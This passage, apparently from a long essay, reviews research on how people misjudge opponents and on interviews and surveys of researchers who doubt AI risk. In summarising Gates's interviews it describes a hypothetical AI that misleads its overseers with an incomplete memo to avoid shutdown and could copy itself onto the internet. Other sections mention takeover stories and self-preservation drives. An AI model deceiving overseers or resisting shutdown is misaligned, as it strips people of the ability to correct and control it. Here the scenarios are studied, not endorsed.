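Some of the exaggeration might come from how the questions were worded. The students who rated the abortion stories had to guess the views of a "typical" opponent, and some may have pictured the most recognisable kind of activist. In the Howard Beach study, the researchers instead asked students to guess the average answer of a precisely defined group of participants, and the exaggeration remained. The researchers couldn't rule out that some students still pictured an extreme case, and they warned against generalising from small samples at one university.

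Larger and later studies found much the same thing. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (2012), Jesse Graham, Brian Nosek and Jonathan Haidt had 2,212 Americans fill in a questionnaire about moral concerns such as fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. Some answered for themselves, and others answered as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. People knew which side cared more about each concern, but they exaggerated the differences, for their own side as well as the other. Liberals were the least accurate. *Naive Realism in the Unmarried Cohabitation Controversy in the United States*, by McCracken and McGlone, found false polarisation in a dispute over whether couples should live together before marriage. Van Boven, Judd and Sherman (2012) cite eight papers on how people perceive polarisation, going back to 1972, and say that people often exaggerate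 it.

### Scoring ideological Turing tests

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned Caplan's idea into an experiment and found that many people write their opponents' arguments well, despite what the results above might suggest. They recruited 600 people in Britain, 100 from each side of the disputes over Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Each wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with these reasons, without knowing who had written them. Ten people from each side rated every reason.

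A reason written by an opponent passed if people who held the position agreed with it at least as much as with the average reason from their own side. About 71% of the opponents' attempts passed in the dispute over veganism, 65% in the one over Brexit and 54% in the one over vaccines. Neither side of any dispute was clearly better at writing reasons that passed.

The comparison with genuine reasons mattered because non-vegans were lukewarm about everyone's arguments for eating meat, including those by other non-vegans, and agreed very slightly more with the arguments for veganism. A simpler standard, which required raters to choose "agree" or "strongly agree", therefore made it look as if vegans understood meat-eaters badly. Only 32% of the vegans' attempts passed, against 71% of the non-vegans'. A researcher who tested how well people concerned about AI imitate sceptics would also need to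 know how much sceptics agree with each other's arguments, since a sceptic might reject a good imitation of another sceptic just as she might reject the real person's argument.

People who passed thought somewhat better of their opponents. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed denied that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed by the simpler standard denied that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. By the comparative standard, the figures were 58% and 56%. Most of these differences are small, and the experiment cannot show whether understanding leads to respect or the reverse.

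Brand and colleagues had also predicted that people who read more about a topic, or discussed it more often with opponents, would pass more often, but they found no such benefit. For veganism, people who did more of either were less likely to pass by the simpler standard. The measure was rough, because participants reported their own habits and nobody recorded what they read. Still, a person can read about a dispute for years and see only one side's writing.

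The test was easier than the one Caplan proposed. Each reason was short, nobody could ask the writer a follow-up question, and the researchers rewrote everything in the first person and removed insults. One participant had written that opponents were "idiots" who expected vaccines to make them magnetic, but raters saw only the expectation, stated in the first person. This editing prevents failures like Somin's, whose writing lacked the aggressive tone his readers were used to. But it also removes evidence of how a writer thinks about the other side. Raters judged only whether they agreed, so a writer could pass with a bland statement that few people would reject but nobody considers their main reason.

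*Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test* came closer to the original idea. The study randomly assigned Americans from both parties to write 100 words on why they were a Democrat or why they were a Republican, so some had to pretend. It then tested whether readers could tell the pretenders from real party members. Members of both parties wrote convincing impressions. The study had 1,648 participants, according to one author's post on the blog Experimental History.

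These successes are compatible with false polarisation. A pro-choice student can know that pro-life campaigners talk about the rights of the unborn and still be wrong about how many of them expect illegal abortions to kill women. Writing a plausible argument for a group requires knowing what its members often say, but predicting their answers also requires knowing how many of them believe it, how strongly, and what else they believe that rarely comes up in arguments. This additional knowledge is more useful for finding a crux.

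Arguing for the other side can also change the person who does it. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025), 203 people debated or wrote about divisive issues, some defending their own position and some the opposite one. Those who argued the opposite side became less hostile to opponents and shifted their own stance. However, people who become less hostile could still be wrong about what their opponents believe.

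### Mistaken accounts of one's own reasons

All these experiments check guesses against what people reported about themselves. In the study of couples, a prediction was correct if it matched the number the partner wrote down. That is reasonable when the question is what someone likes. Eyal and colleagues point out that people's reports of their conscious beliefs and attitudes predict their behaviour better than other measures do, but they are more doubtful about asking people to explain their own mental processes. Asking sceptics for their real objection partly means asking for such an explanation, because they have to say which of their beliefs their conclusion rests on.

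The classic source for this doubt is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what caused their judgments, so they work out a plausible cause, much as they would for a stranger, and are right when it happens to be the real one.

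Newell and Shanks (2014) argued that the shoppers may have been right about the stockings. If people look from left to right and prefer the latest pair unless it seems worse, they are comparing quality, as they said, and position matters only because it sets the order in which they compare the pairs. Ericsson and Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), accepted that people often invent answers when asked afterwards why they did something, but argued that they can accurately report what they are thinking while they do a task. For AI risk, this suggests asking Ben to think aloud as he estimates the chance of catastrophe, before asking him to justify the number.

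Researchers use choice-blindness experiments to get people to give mistaken explanations of their choices. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give a participant the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

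Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) did the same with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They gave 160 people a survey on a clipboard with a hidden patch of glue. When the participants turned the page, two of the statements they had rated changed to say the opposite, while their ratings stayed the same. Someone who had agreed that a practice was wrong now appeared to have agreed that it was acceptable. The researchers then asked the participants to explain their answers. At least one of the two reversed statements was accepted by 69% of them, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

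Some participants may have noticed the change and kept quiet out of politeness, or concluded that they had misread the statement. But later work suggests that more than politeness was involved. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that people's political attitudes moved towards the false answers, especially when they had given reasons for them, and that the shift was still present a week later. An interviewer who presses a sceptic to justify an answer might therefore help create the view they are trying to discover.

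These studies support Yudkowsky's suspicion that a stated reason may not be what produced a conclusion, but they don't support guessing at the hidden one. Nisbett and Wilson found that when outsiders guessed what had influenced participants, they tended to name the same causes as the participants and make the same mistakes. The experimenters knew the actual causes only because they had controlled the conditions. A researcher could borrow that method by showing a random selection of sceptics strong evidence against one objection, then comparing their estimates of the risk with the other sceptics' estimates. This would show how much the objection matters to sceptics on average, but not identify the crux for Ana or for Ben.

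### How far this applies to experts

Of these studies, Robinson and Keltner's *Much Ado About Nothing?* (1996) comes closest to a dispute between experts. It tested English professors on both sides of the argument over the Western canon. Traditionalists defended the established great books, and revisionists wanted more books by women and minority authors. From a list of 50 books, each professor chose 15 for an introductory course and guessed which 15 an opponent would choose. The two sides chose differently, but traditionalists overestimated how extreme the revisionists' choices were, while revisionists judged the traditionalists more accurately.

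So people who know a subject professionally may still misjudge what their opponents in it think. Robinson and Keltner suggest that the difference may reflect each side's relation to the status quo. Perhaps challengers have to learn the established view, while its defenders can ignore the challengers' views. It is hard to say which side of the AI debate this would help to understand the other. For decades most AI researchers gave little thought to extinction, so people who worried about it were the challengers, but some of those people now run the largest AI companies.

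Other results apply less easily to debates about AI risk. The couples in the last experiment by Eyal and colleagues had no audience and little reason to lie, whereas a company executive or a well-known sceptic has an audience and a position to protect. Experts also publish their views, so someone who has read Carlsmith's six premises would gain less from interviewing him than a spouse gained from five minutes of questions. Interviews should help most with what experts leave out of their papers, such as what they would conclude if one of their premises failed.

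An ideological Turing test could be either easier or harder when the views are public and technical. An impostor can study the real arguments in detail, but has to get the details right, and the judges may recognise a borrowed sentence. The British and American participants wrote about disputes that most adults in their countries had heard many times, so the results for Brexit and veganism are weak evidence of whether a philosopher could pass for a machine-learning researcher. A test of mutual understanding among forecasters has dealt with AI directly.

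Choice blindness probably matters less for an expert's main conclusion. Someone who has argued for ten years that AI will not seek power would surely notice if a survey recorded the opposite. Choice blindness may matter more for answers an expert has never had to give. If an interviewer asks Ben how likely catastrophe would be if training often produced unintended goals, he may make up a number on the spot and then defend it. Asking him again a few weeks later, in different words and without reminding him of his first answer, would show whether the number was stable.

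Guessing can still be useful if someone checks the guess. *Lifting the curse of knowing* (2021) reports experiments in which people judged whether a less informed reader would notice that a message was sarcastic. They predicted better after learning how such readers had understood it. Before she talks to Ana, Clara could write down the probability she expects Ana to give for each premise, and then compare her list with Ana's answers. If Ana isn't available, Clara could compare it with the answers of a language model playing a sceptic, though those answers would also be guesses.

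## Interviews with people who doubt AI risk

The simplest way to learn why someone doubts AI risk is to ask, and several interviewers did so between 2019 and 2022. The interviews predate ChatGPT, so the people they questioned were judging much weaker systems than today's. But the interviewers asked for reasons as well as conclusions, and many of the reasons were about how people would behave, which can't be settled just by looking at newer AI systems.

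### Ninety-seven machine-learning researchers

The largest set of interviews is by Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, who interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to *Interviews*, the project's overview page, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. The other five were recommended. Participants did not have to be sceptics. In a talk at Stanford that June, Gates (2022) said the invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid biasing the sample.

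Random selection did less to make the sample representative than it could have, because fewer than 5% of the people invited agreed to an interview, by Gates's recollection. Gates thought those who agreed were friendly, had time to spare or wanted the payment. Of the 97 interviewees, 87 were men and 38 were PhD students, and the median age was 30. The results are therefore weak evidence about the views of the senior scientists who dominate public arguments.

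Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered three claims. Gates first described the progress from 2012 to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and asked whether anyone would ever build an AI that could do the job of a chief executive or a scientist. Next, Gates imagined telling such a "CEO AI" to maximise profits without exploiting people or running out of money, and pointed out how hard it is to put human wishes into mathematics. Gates then asked whether the researcher agreed that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates called this the alignment problem. Finally, in this scenario, the CEO AI notices that its plans fail if someone shuts it down, so it sends its overseers a one-page memo that leaves things out. Gates asked whether the researcher agreed that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being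 shut off or limited, and that this is dangerous. This is the argument from instrumental convergence, which Gates called instrumental incentives.

A colleague, Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang, then read the transcripts and tagged the answers. Another colleague, Maheen Shermohammed, analysed the tags. The same interviewee could receive conflicting tags.

| Claim | Accepted it at some point | Never accepted it | No clear answer | Rejected it at some point |
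|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone will build general AI | 73 | 21 | 3 | 30 |
| Alignment argument | 55 | 40 | 2 | 58 |
| Instrumental-incentive argument | 55 | 36 | 6 | 51 |

The analysis counted anyone who ever accepted an argument as accepting it, which gives 57% for each of the two arguments. But 58 people rejected the alignment argument at some point, so at least 18 must have both accepted and rejected it. It would be equally accurate to report that most of these researchers accepted the argument or that most rejected it. Counting only people who accepted it and never rejected it would give a figure of at most 37.

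Some of the 18 interviewees probably changed their minds while they talked. Others may have been answering different halves of the question. Someone who expects an AI to misunderstand its instructions, but expects engineers to notice and fix this, agrees with the first half of the alignment claim and disagrees with the second. A separate question about each half would have distinguished these people from those who think the AI would understand its instructions.

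The tagging was also rough, since Huang did most of it with occasional corrections from Gates, and nobody checked it systematically. Gates also skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed uninterested. In the talk, Gates remembered the researchers as much less willing to accept the third claim than the earlier ones, but the final count for the two arguments was the same. Either the tags missed how reluctantly people agreed or Gates's impression was wrong, and the published counts don't show which.

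### What the researchers objected to

Researchers who rejected the alignment argument commonly gave one of five reasons:

- normal progress in AI will solve the problem;
- humans have alignment problems too;
- people will test systems before using them;
- designers won't give a system the kind of objective that causes trouble;
- alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

Against the instrumental-incentive argument, they mostly replied that designers would avoid such objectives or that humans or other AIs would keep watch.

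Several of these objections are mainly about the people who build AI systems. They are objections to step 4 of the five-step argument for catastrophe, the claim that people will fail to notice or correct the problem in time. A concerned reader who responds with more examples of AI systems pursuing the wrong goal would be defending step 3, which these researchers may already accept. It would be more useful to ask them what they expect a test to catch, and what a company would do if a profitable system failed it.

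Some researchers were more concerned about other problems but didn't reject the arguments. Seventeen said that misuse of AI was the bigger problem, and 11 thought AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Gates suspected that Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began during the interviews, had affected some answers. Among those who thought nobody would ever build general AI, the most common reason was that they couldn't see current progress leading to it. That answer has held up worst, because it was based on the systems of early 2022.

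In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), a computational neuroscientist responded to the alignment argument by saying, "Oh, I completely agree." The neuroscientist doubted that a society or a company could ever agree on what the objective should be, but also expected general AI to be at least 50 years away and named climate change, pandemics and nuclear war as likelier causes of collapse. Tagging the response "valid" would count this person among those who accept the case for AI risk, even though their view of step 1 leaves them unworried.

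The neuroscientist doubted AI progress, arguing that researchers don't understand what their algorithms have learned and will get stuck because of it. When Gates mentioned the unexpected successes of DeepMind and OpenAI, the neuroscientist conceded that they were impressive but remained sceptical. The neuroscientist added that it was not the kind of work they wanted to do, "which is maybe biasing my response", an admission few people would volunteer in a published article.

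### When the interviewer argues back

Gates often debated with the interviewees. When they said people could physically stop a dangerous AI, Gates replied that an AI that reasons as well as a human might foresee this and copy itself onto the internet. When they said machines lack human creativity, Gates pointed out that evolution had produced humans without an engineer. Gates was not neutral, and told the Stanford audience that there was "a very good possibility that we'll die early from AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

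Arguing back can bring out objections that a questionnaire would miss, like Ben's worry about rival countries. But when several researchers wanted to talk about consciousness, Gates steered them away from it because an AI could be dangerous without being conscious. This is a poor way to find out what people think, since consciousness may have been the real objection for some of them, and the transcripts would show only that they had raised it.

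The debate also changed some answers. Of the 30 people who said at some point that general AI would never happen, nine also gave a date for it. The analysts checked four of these transcripts and found that the date came later in the conversation. Gates asked some interviewees whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 of 58 said yes, though Gates tended not to ask people who seemed immovable.

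In late July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the participants and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates's team took this as a sign that the interviews had gone well. The interviews may have persuaded people, but the question didn't cover which beliefs had changed or in which direction, so a researcher who came away thinking the case for AI risk weaker than expected could also have answered yes. People who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely than the others to report a lasting effect (45% did). The study also had no comparison group, and striking new systems such as the image generator DALL-E 2 had appeared since the interviews.

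The persuasion in these interviews makes sceptics' views harder to study, because their answers depend on when they were given. An answer from the fifth minute reflects what a researcher believed beforehand, but by the fiftieth they have heard the case from someone friendly and well prepared. The counts in the table mix early and late answers. An interviewer could instead ask for a probability before and after each argument. The difference would roughly measure how much that argument matters to the person, although some of it would be politeness.

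The follow-up also gives a reason to doubt people's predictions about themselves. In the interviews, 13 researchers said they might be interested in working on long-term safety, but none of them later reported doing anything new. The 12 researchers who did report doing something new had all said they weren't interested or had given no answer. These numbers are small, but they fit the evidence that people can't reliably explain their own reasons.

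In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, a post from May 2022, Gates compared the interviews to therapy because in both, the relationship between the two people affects how openly they talk, regardless of how good the arguments are. Gates recommended the transcripts to people who wanted to do outreach. The team later published 83 transcripts with an interactive guide to the arguments, and when it announced the "AI Risk Discussions" website, it said it hoped people would forward the site to technical researchers. Gates was trying to learn researchers' objections and overcome them in the same hour, and the second aim probably affected which objections were fully discussed, though this doesn't make the answers false.

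A commenter on the May post said that people in AI safety often assume other researchers haven't thought much about the subject, and saw the transcripts as evidence against this. Gates replied that the assumption was true of most of the conference sample, but that the five recommended researchers had thought about alignment an unusual amount. Of all 97 interviewees, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Many were therefore inventing an answer on the spot. This matters for interpreting their objections, whether or not unfamiliarity also explains their low concern.

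### Sceptics inside effective altruism

Lukas Trötzmüller interviewed 22 people who already knew the arguments for *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (2022). They belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Half had spent between 10 and 50 hours on the subject, and another 40% had spent at least 100. He recruited them online by asking for people who thought concerns about advanced AI were overblown, and accepted anyone who doubted that general AI could plausibly cause extinction or who thought effective altruists overrated AI safety.

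The second criterion let in people who were not sceptics in the sense of thinking catastrophe unlikely. One interviewee thought AI safety was overrated because the people working on it were good enough to prevent disaster: "I have a lot of faith in them." Someone like this might accept every premise about the machines. Evidence that safety researchers are struggling would be more likely to change their mind than another explanation of instrumental convergence.

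Other objections rarely appear in lists of standard counterarguments. One person thought general AI would never arrive because "I do not believe our society will be stable long enough". Another asked why, if the danger was so great, we were "not talking about a total ban on AI development". This person inferred that people concerned about AI risk didn't fully believe their own argument, since they weren't calling for a ban. Prominent concerned people have since done so, which means this critic either no longer has that objection or has found that it wasn't the real one.

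A third interviewee called AI safety "the perfect mind virus for people in tech", because it implies that their everyday work is the most important thing in history. The remark reflects something about whom the speaker trusts, but it proves nothing about AI, since a flattering belief can be true. Several others were suspicious for similar reasons, because so many of the arguments led back to Yudkowsky and a few other thinkers, or because AI researchers had a financial interest in the conclusion. Such people would probably give more weight to an independent scientist who reached the same view than to a better essay by Yudkowsky.

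The more familiar objections were often vivid too. A translator had heard for decades that machines were about to take over translation, but still had to correct their mistakes, and so doubted forecasts of rapid progress. Another interviewee could not see how an AI without a body would "destroy my desk", and thought it less dangerous than a person with a gun. These are objections to steps 1 and 5, which Gates's questions about alignment and shutdown hardly covered.

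Trötzmüller said he wanted to understand people, not convince them, although he raised counterarguments when he thought they would clarify a position. When he shortened a long answer, he asked the interviewee to approve his version, which is close to Rapoport's first rule. He deliberately did not count how often each argument came up, so his list shows the range of objections but not which are common. He believed in a substantial risk himself, found only a few of the arguments convincing, and hoped the interviews would help people communicate AI safety better. An interviewer with that purpose may be inclined to assume that people object because they haven't read enough. That was probably true of some of his interviewees, but it is a less plausible explanation for those who had spent more than 100 hours on the subject.

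### Optimists who thought the risk was about 10%

In 2019, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed prominent researchers who were relatively optimistic that people would develop advanced AI safely. Bergal (2020) names five in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. Shah summarised all the interviews except Davis's, including his own, in an edition of his Alignment Newsletter.

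Most people would consider two of these optimists concerned about AI risk. Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. Shah thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without extra work by people who specialise in preventing one. They were optimists compared with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Those researchers thought the problem was so hard that trial and error would produce solutions that only appeared to work.

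All four people in Shah's summary found the traditional arguments for AI risk fairly unconvincing and thought sudden jumps in AI's abilities unlikely. Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to improve gradually, so problems would show up in weaker systems first, and researchers would fix them because nobody wants an AI that disobeys. This is a more careful version of what many of Gates's interviewees said about testing. Shah said that if progress came in a sudden jump instead, he would put the chance of catastrophe at about 70% rather than roughly 10%, though with much less confidence in the higher number. The speed of progress is therefore a very large crux for him.

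The others named different evidence. Christiano would worry more if an AI behaved well until it had a chance to turn on its makers, and then turned on them without causing a catastrophe. Gleave would worry more if he saw an arms race or solid evidence for some of the more speculative dangers, and less if ordinary AI researchers started working on safety unprompted. Hanson, an economist, was closest to a sceptic. He expected progress to take centuries and thought it worth having perhaps a hundred people pay attention to the problem. He also feared that thousands of enthusiastic "fans" would predict doom so confidently that people would stop listening when it failed to arrive. Seven years of progress have produced a lot of evidence on these points, so interviewing the same people again would show whether the cruxes they named were real.

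Bergal noticed that many of the reasons were not technical, even though most of the interviewees were technical researchers. One question was about institutions: whether companies will stop and repair a faulty system or patch it and carry on. Bergal thought economists or sociologists might answer some questions of this kind better than safety researchers. If so, the two sides could agree completely about how neural networks work and still disagree about the danger.

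The optimists admitted that they didn't understand their opponents well either. Gleave said it bothered him not to know why others had reached different conclusions. Shah didn't clearly understand why MIRI expected a sudden jump, and thought that hearing its reasons would move him towards its view. Hanson complained that once Yudkowsky and others had funding, they stopped engaging with critics, except to hurry to answer careless remarks by famous people at conferences. This is one side's account of an old quarrel, but it describes how a movement that chooses which critics to answer by their status could end up answering weak arguments without intending to.

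### What safety researchers believe

A sceptic who wants to avoid the same mistake can read *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024). Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and the safety organisation FAR AI published the results. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause an existential catastrophe, what could prevent one, and what mistakes the safety community had made.

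The most common answer was the story that sceptics usually attack, in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control. But only seven people accepted it to some degree, and two explicitly disagreed with it. McLean warns that the other eight did not necessarily reject it, because he didn't raise every topic with everyone. Still, he found more opposition to the standard view than he expected.

Alex Turner thought the takeover story relied on an outdated picture of AI as a genie that takes every request too literally. He said language models usually do what the user had in mind, so if an AI ever took over, it would be because a human had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1% and worried more about AI locking in extreme inequality, which she put at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems unable to follow social and legal rules would destroy the trust that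 banks and courts depend on, and that the economy might never recover. Daniel Filan imagined AIs running the world and leaving humans Australia as a kind of wildlife preserve.

Hadfield's scenario is close to the accumulative hypothesis and doesn't require a takeover. The interviewees also shared some of the sceptics' complaints. They said their own community's mistakes included relying too much on theory, being insular and putting people off with extreme views. Trötzmüller's interviewees had said much the same.

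McLean chose people for variety, seniority and ease of contact, and everyone he approached was at least somewhat convinced that AI is an existential risk. He invited some MIRI staff, but none were available. Their absence is a serious gap because several participants criticised MIRI and nobody from MIRI was there to reply. It also means the interviews understate how many safety researchers think catastrophe is very likely. Most of the quoted participants spoke under their own names, which lets readers check the quotations but gave the speakers a reason to be careful about what they said.

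### Interviews from 2025

More recent interviews suggest that the subject of the dispute has changed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked about AI that helps to build better AI, which might lead to very rapid progress. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself in this way. In 2022, by contrast, 21 of Gates's 97 interviewees thought general AI would never exist.

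The two groups aren't comparable enough to show a trend. Field and colleagues looked for people who had published or thought about the subject, invited 182, and found 10 of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. A severe risk is also not necessarily an existential one. One author developed the categories alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the participants' positions for the charts. But the content of the objections had changed. Sixteen transcripts contained doubts about explosive growth, mostly about particular limits such as computing power, data, or an AI's ability to tell a good research idea from a bad one. A participant from an AI company said that the change would be gradual and visible, which was also the optimists' view in 2019. However, 17 transcripts raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, which the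 optimists had expected not to happen.

Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers thought academics hadn't seen how fast things were moving, and sceptics said companies exaggerate because they depend on investors. Both explanations may be right, but the academics' remarks about their own profession are more informative. A professor said that in academia "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", and a PhD student said that people who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots. If such pressure is common, academics' published doubts may overstate their private ones. The participants could say this because the interviewers had promised them anonymity.

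Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change people's minds, and such evidence or milestones to watch for came up in 22 of the 25 transcripts. The most common examples were about programming. One professor suggested an AI that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library that many AI researchers use.

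## Surveys and probabilities for each premise

An interviewer can ask what someone meant, but somebody then has to decide how to count the answers, as Gates's team found with the 97 researchers. A questionnaire gives everyone the same statements, so anyone can count the answers and see which beliefs tend to go together. But people can only react to the objections the surveyor thought of.

### Field's survey of reasons

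Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) is the survey that asks most directly about reasons. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

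Field used a language model to pick out the main objections in 42 of Gates's transcripts, then turned the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| Statement | Respondents who agreed | Academics' average | Industry average | Safety researchers' average |
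|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.36 | 3.71 |
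| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

People who thought the risks were overstated also tended to think that AIs would be tools and that someone could switch them off. People who expected AIs to have drives for self-preservation tended to think researchers should be concerned. Field describes these as two world views, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent".

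But these are groups of answers that go together, and one respondent can give answers from more than one group. If 77% said researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% said such risks were overstated, at least 20% must have said both. A person can consistently think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and that it still deserves research.

On average, safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect drives for self-preservation, but far less likely to think that people could always turn off a misbehaving system. This suggests that the two groups disagree more about step 4 of the argument for catastrophe, whether people can correct the problem in time. Many of Gates's interviewees also objected to that step.

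### Whether ignorance explains scepticism

Respondents also rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results don't support this.) The people who knew the safety terms least were the least concerned. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, in which case many sceptics need an introduction to the subject more than a rebuttal.

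The link is fairly weak, however. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Among people who knew the term, 29% expected AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest.

Even this difference may be largely due to a handful of safety researchers. Their averages in the table are all exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. They know the vocabulary because of their work, and nearly all of them take the risk seriously. If all seven knew instrumental convergence well, they made up roughly a third of everyone who did. Recalculating the correlation without them would test this. Field acknowledges the wider problem that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

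Concern can also cause familiarity, since people who find the first argument they read convincing have more reason to keep reading. A survey taken at one moment can't show which came first.

The choice of terms matters too, because people can understand an idea without knowing its name. Of Field's respondents, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, though many of them probably practise it every week. It means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data. And 51% expected drives for self-preservation to emerge in advanced AI, more than twice the share who knew the term "instrumental convergence", which covers such drives, well. Field also found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine-learning terms. A sceptic could argue from this that concern comes from not knowing how AI works, but that argument would have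 the same flaws.

Field's survey included a more direct test, in which each participant read one of four short texts. The texts were assigned at random, so participants' own interests didn't determine what they read. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect.

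This is only weak evidence against the ignorance theory. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and five minutes is too short to learn a field. But sceptical and concerned forecasters had already spent weeks studying the subject together in 2023, and they did not close the gap either. Some of the written comments also came from people who had plainly understood the text. One complained that it extrapolated naively from a graph, and added that if the method worked he would be a very rich investor. A good argument for why this particular trend should continue might answer that objection, but more vocabulary would not.

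### Large surveys of conclusions

Larger surveys measure researchers' conclusions more accurately but usually reveal less about their reasons. AI Impacts, the group that interviewed the optimists in 2019, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. It ran its latest published survey in 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

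In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) uses these figures to argue that the warnings are not a marketing trick, since most of the respondents were academics with no company affiliation. The figures are good evidence for that, but they don't show what the respondents fear. Someone who answers 10% might be thinking of a machine that seizes power, a war fought with AI weapons, or a slow loss of control over the economy. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction, and suspects that the share is low.

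A survey by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), seems to contradict this. They surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. As Tech Brew (2025) reported, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Asked in an open question what one thing worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risk. Writing for the London team in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam says the survey suggests that researchers are not concerned about it. Intelligibberish (2026) went further with the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*.

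The headline doesn't follow, because the question allowed only one answer. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance but is certain that AI will spread disinformation could reasonably name disinformation, so saying that 97% of researchers are unworried about extinction misrepresents the survey. Researchers can also be optimistic about AI overall and still have a serious worry. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Saying that most researchers expect a catastrophe would still misrepresent this survey.

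Still, the open question shows what people think of without prompting, which a request for a probability does not. A researcher who first thinks of disinformation may accept every step of the argument for catastrophe but care more about disinformation.

Other surveys use similar words for different outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts answered in three rounds and judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. Its examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That sum is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise, so someone could expect several such catastrophes and still be sceptical about existential ones. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more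 than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. They could be worried about extinction, unemployment or cyberattacks.

### Non-response and careless guesses

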